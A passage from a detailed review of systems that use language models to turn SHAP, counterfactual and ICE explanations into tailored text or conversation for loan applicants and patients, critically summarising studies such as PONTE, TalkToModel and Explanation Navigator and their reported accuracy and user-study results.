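- *actionability*, from a diagnosis of the decision to concrete steps for changing it

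The numbers start from a typical profile for the reader's role, such as patient or clinician. A language model receives them and the toolkit's results in labelled fields, then drafts the text. The system can also supply passages from medical or financial documents, so that background claims have a source other than the language model's memory.

Each draft goes through three checks. First, the language model has to tag every number, and ordinary code compares the tagged numbers with the toolkit's output. Second, the text must mention every feature that the counterfactual changes. Third, a language model scores the style on the same four scales, and the draft fails if it is too far from the target. PONTE sends the reasons for any failure back to the writer and allows up to ten attempts.

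The reader can then comment in ordinary language. Another language model translates the comment into a change $\Delta_t$ between −1 and 1 on each scale, and PONTE updates the preferences $s_t$ by

$$s_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(s_t + 0.2\,\Delta_t),$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the applicant starts at 0.5 on every scale and asks for fewer figures and more advice. The strongest possible response lowers technicality to 0.3 and raises actionability to 0.7. Getting from 0.5 to either end of a scale takes at least three comments, which stops one careless remark from transforming the text.

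The number check is the best part of the design because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. But it covers only figures, so "Your income is fine" would pass. If the tolerance of 0.05 applies directly to SHAP values, a text could also report +0.02 as −0.02 and still pass. Because the applicant's counterfactual changes only debt, a text that never mentioned income would count as complete.

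### Who tested PONTE

Vineis and colleagues first compared PONTE with a single unchecked draft from the same language model. They used 100 cases for each combination of dataset and model, with one dataset on diabetes and the other on consumer loans.

| Data | Language model | Complete: one draft | Complete: PONTE | Right style: one draft | Right style: PONTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
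| Diabetes | GPT-OSS 20B | 95% | 97% | 39% | 94% |
| Loans | Kimi K2.5 | 88% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Loans | GPT-OSS 20B | 91% | 98% | 86% | 99% |

The figures were already correct in 96% to 99% of single drafts, and in all of PONTE's texts. Successful runs needed fewer than two steps on average. The gains in completeness are convincing, but the gains in style are less so, because PONTE rewrites each text until a language model approves of its style, and the table also measures style by a language model's approval.

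The next test examined how well PONTE learned from simulated readers' feedback. A language model played patients, clinicians, loan applicants and bank officers, and commented on texts about the 50 highest-risk cases. PONTE reached the preferences assigned to these characters in 94% to 98% of runs, after an average of 1.9 rounds of feedback. It needed about twice as many rounds with the lay characters as with the professionals to move the same distance on the preference scales.

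Three real people then did the same job. They succeeded in 75% of the diabetes runs and all of the loan runs, in two to two and a half rounds on average. Another 17 people read finished texts and rated each of the four qualities as low, medium or high. Their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the intended levels. They were best at recognising technicality and worst at recognising depth.

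All 20 participants played assigned roles, so the explanations were not about decisions on their own loans or health and were not tailored to their own preferences. The experiments are good evidence that PONTE can write in a requested style and that people can recognise it, but they don't show that readers would request the style that helps them most, or that they would understand the decision better once they had it. Vineis and colleagues left faithfulness out of the human studies because they considered it "guaranteed by construction", but that is true only of what the checks cover.

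### ProfileXAI and Explingo

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) also varies the computation. The system runs SHAP, LIME and anchors on every case, then picks one using measures of explanation quality. A language model writes the result for one of three fixed profiles: a machine-learning engineer, an expert in the field or a non-technical reader.

The explanation method depends on the case, not the reader. A developer and an applicant who ask about the same refusal get an explanation from the same method in different words. But one refused applicant might receive a list of scores and another a rule such as "heavy debt means refusal", regardless of what either wanted to know.

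It is also unclear how to use the measures to choose an explanation method. On two medical datasets, LIME had lower infidelity than SHAP, and anchors used the fewest features. But infidelity needs a score for each feature, so it doesn't apply to anchors, and Corrales and colleagues give no formula for weighing one measure against another. SHAP got the highest satisfaction ratings, 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5, but the ratings came from a language model playing the readers, and no people took part.

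Explingo uses sample texts instead of profiles. The developer writes three to five in the style the readers want, and a language model called the Narrator imitates them when it turns SHAP values into prose. A second component, the Grader, scores each explanation for accuracy, completeness, fluency (similarity to the samples) and conciseness. The developer can set a minimum grade, and readers see the ordinary chart when an explanation scores below it.

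Giving the system samples to imitate made its output more fluent but less accurate. On a scale where 4 is perfect, average accuracy fell from 4.0 with no samples to 3.3 with one and 3.1 with five, while fluency rose from 2.5 to about 3.6. The best compromise combined one handwritten sample with three generated ones that had already earned high grades, and scored 3.8 for accuracy and 3.7 for fluency.

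The Grader that assigned those grades agreed with human labels on accuracy for 96% of 50 test texts, and did equally well for completeness. But it gave every text in one set about malicious PDF files zero for accuracy, probably because the samples used words like "larger" and the Grader had no information about typical file sizes. It also failed a correct text about a poisonous mushroom. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from grading errors. Zytek and colleagues did not test the texts on readers.

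### Errors that rewriting introduces

The most detailed evidence on mistakes comes from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They gave five language models the top three SHAP values for each of 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs or education, and compared the resulting texts with the SHAP output.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct |
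|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% |

All five were good at copying values. The weaker ones often got the direction wrong, and in 86% of those errors the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. An example would be giving the loan applicant's middle income as a reason for the refusal, although income gets +0.125. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". They are hard to spot because readers would expect to hear them.

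Some texts contained invented reasons. When all three SHAP values favoured a student, two of the language models still mentioned a problem, writing of "challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini wrote to employees with outside job offers that they had few such offers, and suggested that this showed a lack of confidence in their current role.

The errors also affected women more than men. The employment model treated one to five years of experience as favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. Women in the data had that much experience more often than men, so the text correctly described the most important feature as favourable or unfavourable for 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding the employees' sex from the language model would not fix this, because the error came from the experience figure.

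Stronger language models make fewer of these mistakes, and none of the five is among the best available in late 2026. But a bank that keeps its customers' data on its own computers may have to use a small model, and the small ones did worst here.

Better checks can also help. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft, compares them with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. This would catch a draft that wrongly counted the applicant's income against them, but it would miss "you don't need to improve it", which draws a false conclusion from the correct direction.

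Adapting explanations for different readers can make them less accurate, even when the system includes a review step. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, which uses separate planning, writing and reviewing steps to turn the same SHAP values into texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. The patient texts leave out the raw figures and give more prominence to features a patient could change, such as body mass index. They conveyed the right direction of effect for only 70% of features, compared with nearly 100% in the clinician texts. The measure seems to count missing directions as well as wrong ones, so some of the loss may be deliberate simplification. However, patient texts from a basic prompt that only named the audience conveyed the right direction for 99% of features. Three language models used as judges still ranked XstrAI's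 patient texts first.

### How personal the text really is

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue that technical explanations describe how an algorithm decided, while practitioners want to know "Why does this make sense?" They argue that generative AI can answer that question in terms suited to each person. They draw on theory, fieldwork with six nurses and interviews with six AI experts. They present design principles and mock-ups but do not test a working system.

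People want that question answered, but it assumes the decision makes sense. A language model asked to justify a refusal will usually find a justification, whether or not the bank's model used it. Zytek and colleagues want future texts to explain why an old house is worth more, for example by mentioning its better building materials. Better materials might raise the price of old houses, but a SHAP value for the year of construction is not evidence that they do.

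Readers also tend to trust fluent text. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, generated text raised people's ratings of their own understanding, and their trust in the predictions also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5. Nearly all of that rise was statistically linked to the feeling of understanding, which the researchers admit could be an illusion. Every participant saw the same text for a given plot, so personalisation can't explain the higher ratings. A system that personalises its texts should therefore have to raise ratings more than a single well-written text shown to everyone.

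In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who had no means of checking an AI's answer. Explanations made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. These explanations were language models' accounts of their own answers and did not draw on toolkit outputs, so the result may not fully apply to systems that rewrite those outputs. But a loan applicant who receives a persuasive letter and has no access to the model is in much the same position as the people in the study.

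The systems differ in what they adapt and in how much their makers know about real readers:

| System | Wording | Content | Computation | Readers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PONTE | Four scales, updated from comments | Varies with depth and actionability | Same for every reader | 20 people in assigned roles; a language model |
| ProfileXAI | Three profiles | Varies by profile | Varies by case, not by reader | A language model |
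| Explingo | Imitates sample texts | Follows the samples | Same for every reader | None |
| XstrAI | Three profiles | Reordered and simplified for patients | Same for every reader | 15 people; language models |

Researchers disagree about how far to tailor explanations beyond readers' broad roles. Vineis and colleagues cite some who tailor them to individual traits and others who call this a "rabbit hole". Some weak evidence suggests that roles are too coarse. In PONTE's survey, the nine people with a computing background rated the texts higher than the four from economics or finance, although all were playing the same characters. XstrAI's judges agreed closely about the best texts for patients and data scientists but not about those for clinicians, which suggests that no single style suits all clinicians. Opinions from real readers are scarcer. The five lay people who read XstrAI's patient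 texts gave them 4.2 out of 5 for understandability but only 3.5 for usefulness, and Musicco and colleagues treat the survey as preliminary.

Giving a language model more personal information about the reader can make its explanation less complete. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of rejected law-school applicants, it told 38% of non-white applicants that characteristics such as race had played no part, compared with 12% of white applicants. The texts were limited to 250 words, so these assurances left less room for the explanation. Texts for non-white applicants mentioned about 15% of the features outside the top three when the model was given their race, and 28% when it wasn't.

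To help a loan applicant, a system usually needs to know their circumstances more than their style preferences. None of PONTE's four scales can record that someone is unable to pay off their debt. Such an applicant could ask for plainer language and more advice, and get a clear, friendly letter recommending that they pay it off. To avoid that, the system would have to pass the constraint to DiCE, run the search again, and tell the applicant if it found nothing.

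## Conversational systems that choose explanations and state their limits

When an applicant has a follow-up question about a refusal letter, someone has to run another calculation to answer it. Conversational systems let people request that calculation in ordinary language. TalkToModel, an early example, matches each question with a suitable method and returns the result. Explanation Navigator, a research system from September 2026, also tells people when the explanation they have isn't enough to answer their question.

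### How TalkToModel answers a question

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, argue that people struggle with explanation methods because they don't know which to choose or how to interpret the results. In TalkToModel, a language model translates each question into a short program, and ordinary code runs it. The available operations include:

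- `filter`, which selects some of the people in the data
- `change`, which alters one of their features
- `predict`, which gets the model's predictions
- `topk`, which lists the most important features
- `cfe`, which finds counterfactuals with DiCE
- `mistakes`, which looks for patterns in the model's errors

The system translates a question about the three most important features for people over 35 into `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. It puts the results into prewritten sentences, so the language model cannot introduce made-up numbers.

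The loan applicant could ask, "Would I get the loan with a high income?" The program would select the applicant's record, change income to high and request a new prediction, which would be 0.45, still a refusal. If the applicant then asked, "What about average debt instead?", another operation would look up the last filter to select the same applicant's record. The prediction would then be 0.60, an approval.

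To train the language model, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates, which the system fills with a dataset's own feature names and values to make tens of thousands of examples. The system prevents the language model from writing anything outside the small programming language, so the program is guaranteed to run, but it may not match the question. On three datasets, the best version wrote exactly the right program for 64% to 77% of test questions. For questions that needed combinations of operations absent from the training examples, the figure was 24% to 51%. The replies restate the calculation, for instance by mentioning the age group, so a careful reader may notice a mistranslation.

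For questions about feature importance, TalkToModel runs Kernel SHAP and four versions of LIME with different kernel widths, and keeps the result that seems most faithful. It takes the $k$ features that a method ranks highest, adds small random changes to them and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}_k = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m_k)\bigr|, \qquad \text{Faith}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Fudge}_k.$$

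Here $\epsilon_n$ is random noise, $m_k$ is 1 for the top $k$ features and 0 for the rest, and $K$ is half the number of features. A method scores well if the prediction is most sensitive to its top features. This is a reasonable test of a ranking, but it ignores whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. It also favours sensitivity to small changes, whereas a Shapley value compares the applicant with a reference input that may be very different. SHAP can therefore score worse than another method even when its values are correct.

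Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each person used each tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
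| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

Healthcare workers got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Most healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, but only 54% of the machine-learning group agreed. One member of that group said they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

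These are large differences, but the participants had the tools open while they answered. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, so the study mostly measured how easily people could look up answers. Every question had an answer, and choosing "could not determine" counted as a failure, so the study couldn't show what people do when the explanation they are reading doesn't contain the answer.

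### What lay people read into an explanation

An explanation's scope is the set of questions it contains enough information to answer. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people were good at interpreting what an explanation stated but bad at noticing what it left unspecified. The explanations that were easiest to understand were also easy to over-interpret. To find out how these mistakes happen, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator* (2026) who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning.

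The interviews used a model that scores requests for a higher credit limit on a scale of 0 to 100 and approves those with at least 50. An applicant called Alex had scored 31. Participants saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for Alex, one at a time. For each explanation, they had to say which features mattered most, whether a feature had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation gives enough information to answer all four questions.

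People usually interpreted the stated information correctly. When the information was missing, they seldom said so, and instead worked out an answer from a guess about how the explanation functioned. The loan table has a counterexample for each of their main guesses:

| Explanation | What people inferred | People, of 9 | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attribution | A feature's sign and size show what changing it would do, so a negative one should go up | 4 | The applicant's debt gets −0.175, but the applicant needs less debt, not more |
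| Counterfactual | The features in the smallest change mattered most to the score | 7 | The low-income borrower with average debt needs only more income, but debt has the larger Shapley value when the applicant is the reference (+0.175 against −0.125) |
| Counterfactual | If a feature has to rise, its present value did harm | 4 | High income with light debt brings approval, but the applicant's income already gets +0.125 against a low-income reference |
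| ICE curves | The steepest or most striking curve belongs to the most important feature | 9 | The income curve rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but income gets zero if the reference borrower also has a middle income |
| ICE curves | The applicant's position on the curve shows whether the feature helped or hurt | 6 | The same point on the income curve goes with +0.125 or −0.075, depending on the reference |
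| ICE curves | The same pattern holds for other applicants | 9 | Moving from low to middle income adds 0.05 with heavy debt and 0.20 with average debt |

Many of these guesses are right in some cases, which makes them harder to give up. One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". That reasoning works for a feature like income, if the reference borrower earns more, but not for debt.

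Xuan and colleagues classify ICE curves as able to show what Alex could change. Participants answered that question by adding up the effects from separate curves, which is reliable only if the features don't interact. For the loan applicant, high income alone adds 0.10 and light debt alone adds 0.30, which suggests a score of 0.75 with both, but the model's actual score is 0.70.

The researchers call these explanations "leaky", after a programmers' term for a simplification that stops working when a detail it hides matters. SHAP's reference input is such a detail. Readers can ignore it if they only want to know which feature lowered the score most, but they need to consider it if they want to know what to change.

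### Why more explanations didn't correct the mistakes

Next, the participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which had everything they needed to answer the four questions. Many stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and concluded that the curves were a good way to rank features. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

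The participants then used a chatbot that, like TalkToModel, matched each question with a suitable explanation. This made the right information easier to get, but the chatbot never mentioned that the earlier explanation couldn't have provided it. Even after reading a SHAP attribution, one participant still thought that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another found it "very confusing" that the overall ranking of features differed from the ranking for Alex.

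Missing information was therefore only part of the problem. People who believe that a steep ICE curve means an important feature have no reason to look elsewhere, and a second chart gives them no reason to doubt the first. This account is plausible, but it comes from nine people who had already practised their wrong answers before they reached the chatbot, and there was no comparison group. The interviews are good evidence that routing can fail to correct a mistake, but not of how often it fails.

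### The four steps of Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues drew on research about correcting misconceptions, which suggests that people need to hear both why their belief is wrong and what to believe instead. Explanation Navigator starts with a single explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps:

1. *Identify the need.* A language model works out what the person is trying to learn.
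2. *Check the scope.* It compares that need with a description of the explanation on the screen. If the explanation can answer the question, the system answers from it and skips the remaining steps.
3. *State the limit.* Otherwise, the system tells the person why this explanation can't answer the question.
4. *Supply another explanation.* It runs a method that can answer the question and tells the person why that method is suitable.

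The descriptions come from a knowledge base that the researchers wrote by hand. Each entry covers the method's purpose, mechanism and boundaries. For ICE curves, the purpose and mechanism follow the usual definition, in which a curve shows one applicant's score as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The boundaries are that the curves apply only to this applicant and can't rank features by their importance to the current score. The boundaries also include mistakes that came up in the interviews.

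Suppose the loan applicant is looking at the SHAP values and asks whether a raise would help. TalkToModel would immediately give the new prediction. Explanation Navigator would first state that the +0.125 for income comes from a comparison with another borrower and doesn't predict the effect of a raise. It would then show the ICE curve for income, which reaches 0.45 and stays below the cut-off. The SHAP values would remain on the screen so the applicant could compare them with the curve.

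The system mentions only the limit that affects the question, because a full list of assumptions would leave the reader to work out which ones mattered. Ordinary code produces the explanations, as in TalkToModel, but a language model, GPT-5.1, chooses the tool and words the reply. The researchers checked 100 of the 1,251 questions that people asked in the later experiment, and GPT-5.1 had chosen the right tool for 83. They didn't report a similar check of how accurately it described the limits.

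A developer also has to keep the knowledge base consistent with the toolkit's settings. For example, the SHAP entry describes a comparison with an average applicant. If the bank used a different reference, that description would be wrong, and the system would repeat it without any caveat to everyone who asked.

### The experiment with 316 people

In the experiment, half the participants saw SHAP attributions and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note about what it shows. A second group could also chat with a restricted system that stated limits but gave no further explanations. A third group could chat with the full system. Both chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

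Everyone then took a ten-question quiz about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation alone | Limits stated | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Attributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
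| Attributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The 16.4% is the most worrying figure, because people who picked options at random would probably have chosen "cannot tell" more often, and the instructions had told every group that the quiz would test whether the chart gave enough information. The ICE curves seem to have led participants to particular wrong answers.

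Stating the limits helped, and adding another explanation helped more. People rated the full system as more useful than the restricted version, but even with the full system they missed over a third of the unanswerable questions. Among those who saw attributions, people who were told only about limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. A bank that only adds warnings to its letters might therefore leave applicants better informed but less satisfied.

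Two of the totals for attributions don't match their parts. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the group with the explanation alone should have averaged about 44.3%, not the reported 49.3%, and the full-system group about 71.6%, not 76.0%. With these corrections, the full system's advantage over the explanation alone would hardly change, but its advantage over stated limits would shrink from 14.5 percentage points to about 10.

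### How far the result can be trusted

Someone who answered "cannot tell" to every question would score 60%, more than either group given the explanation alone and more than the ICE group told only about limits, so caution alone can raise the total score. However, people with the full system did better on the answerable questions, by 12.8 points on attributions and 13.4 on ICE curves. Caution alone would have lowered those scores, so they had learned at least something about which questions each explanation can answer.

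The chat groups also received instructions to look for what the explanation could and couldn't show, with suggested questions much like those in the quiz, such as whether improving the applicant's payment record would raise the score. This coaching weakens the comparison with the groups that had no chatbot, but not the comparison between the two chat systems, because both chat groups saw the same instructions.

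Time is a similar problem, because people with the explanation alone finished in 10.1 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 for those who heard about its limits and 16.2 for those with the full system. The extra five or six minutes of attention to the subject may account for some of the improvement over the explanation alone. The two chat systems differed by only half a minute, so time can't account for much of the full system's advantage. A group that spent the extra minutes reading a printed page about the explanation's limits would have been a better comparison, and a bank could provide such a page much more cheaply than a chat system.

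Xuan and colleagues did not test routing without a stated limit, because it had failed in the interviews. The experiment can therefore show that adding a second explanation to a stated limit helps, but not that stating the limit improves on a second explanation alone. Someone who prefers TalkToModel's simpler design could still argue that the second explanation produced most of the effect.

The participants also took no quiz before they used the chatbot. The researchers describe the system as correcting misinterpretations, but it may have prevented them instead. Prevention would be as useful as correction to an applicant seeing an ICE curve for the first time, but less useful to a loan officer who has been misreading these curves for years.

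The researchers gave the quiz straight after the chat and measured nothing beyond that session. Taking the chatbot away was a good decision because people had to rely on what they had learned. But the experiment can't show whether they would remember it a month later or make better choices about their own credit. It also didn't test counterfactuals, which eight of the nine people in the interviews had misread in some way.

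### Other trials of conversational explanation

One trial did control for time. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed the output of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM for image classifiers to 60 people without a background in explanation research. A third of them discussed it with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for the purpose, and a third with the general model EMCEE was based on. The rest reread the material for 15 minutes, about as long as the average chat. Before and after, everyone had to use only the explanations to choose the most accurate of three classifiers that gave the same answers to five images.

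Improvement differed significantly between the groups, and EMCEE's users did best. This makes it less likely that extra time accounts for all the benefit of a conversation. But with four explanation methods and three groups, there were only five people in each combination. Zhang and colleagues had also chosen images for which the better classifier had the more sensible-looking explanation. That was a fair way to test whether people understood the explanations, but in practice a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence of a good model.

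A chatbot may have no advantage over well-written text. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people the curves of an Explainable Boosting Machine that predicted bicycle rentals. The researchers had trained it on too little data so that it would make noticeable mistakes. Some participants could question a chatbot about the curves, and the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Afterwards, without this help, the chatbot group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and identified 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group. Neither difference was significant, nor was the difference in how well the groups predicted rentals themselves.

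These results are preliminary, and the trial could have missed a moderate benefit because it was small and many participants made little use of the help. The questions were also about the model's behaviour, not about what the curves leave out. Still, the trial is a reason to test Explanation Navigator against a printed list of limits before paying for a chatbot.

The most discouraging evidence comes from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decisions. Some participants had no explanations. The others could consult the same five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chatbot with fixed menus, a version of that chatbot that referred to the person's own reasons, or a free-form chatbot based on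 GPT-4.

| Group | Minutes spent | Final decisions correct | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched to right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 22 | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 29% | 50% |
| Menu chatbot | 52 | 67% | 23% | 60% |
| Menu chatbot using the person's reasons | 45 | 64% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 | 63% | 11% | 48% |

The differences in correct decisions weren't significant. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long as those without explanations, and nearly always gave up a right answer when the model's prediction differed. They also scored lowest on a measure of how well they understood which features mattered. The measure compares the features people used for their own decisions with SHAP's ranking, so a low score might partly reflect independent judgement. But these people seldom rejected the model's advice,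 so independence is unlikely to be the main reason.

He and colleagues suspect that fluent conversation gave people an illusion of understanding, much as plots did for the data scientists who used InterpretML and SHAP. None of their chatbots had Explanation Navigator's check on which questions an explanation can answer. Such a check might have made people more careful, but it concerns the explanation's limits, not the model's accuracy, so a loan officer could understand a SHAP chart perfectly and still follow the model's bad advice.

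In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for explaining a heart disease model. Both offered SHAP, DiCE and what-if tests. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but discarded half the responses, some of which showed signs of AI use. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, all five remaining participants wrongly gave the model's top feature overall when using the dashboard, while four of them answered correctly with the chatbot. The healthcare workers who tested TalkToModel had the same trouble with their dashboard, where almost half of their mistakes were on questions about the top features for individual predictions. A chatbot can avoid this confusion by showing only the result for the patient in question.

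The chatbot in this trial never passes an explanation method's results to the language model. The language model chooses which method to run and tells the user which one, and the software then displays the results in fixed templates. This protects patients' data and prevents the language model from misquoting a number. A similar design could still warn users about an explanation's limits, since most of these limits depend on the method rather than the patient.

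The chat also caused a new mistake. When Barbu and colleagues asked what kind of model made the predictions, one participant named Gemini, the language model behind the chatbot, instead of the decision tree that had assessed the patients. If a bank uses a chatbot to explain its scoring model's decisions, some applicants will probably think the chatbot refused them. All three interviewees wanted the chatbot and the dashboard combined in one tool.
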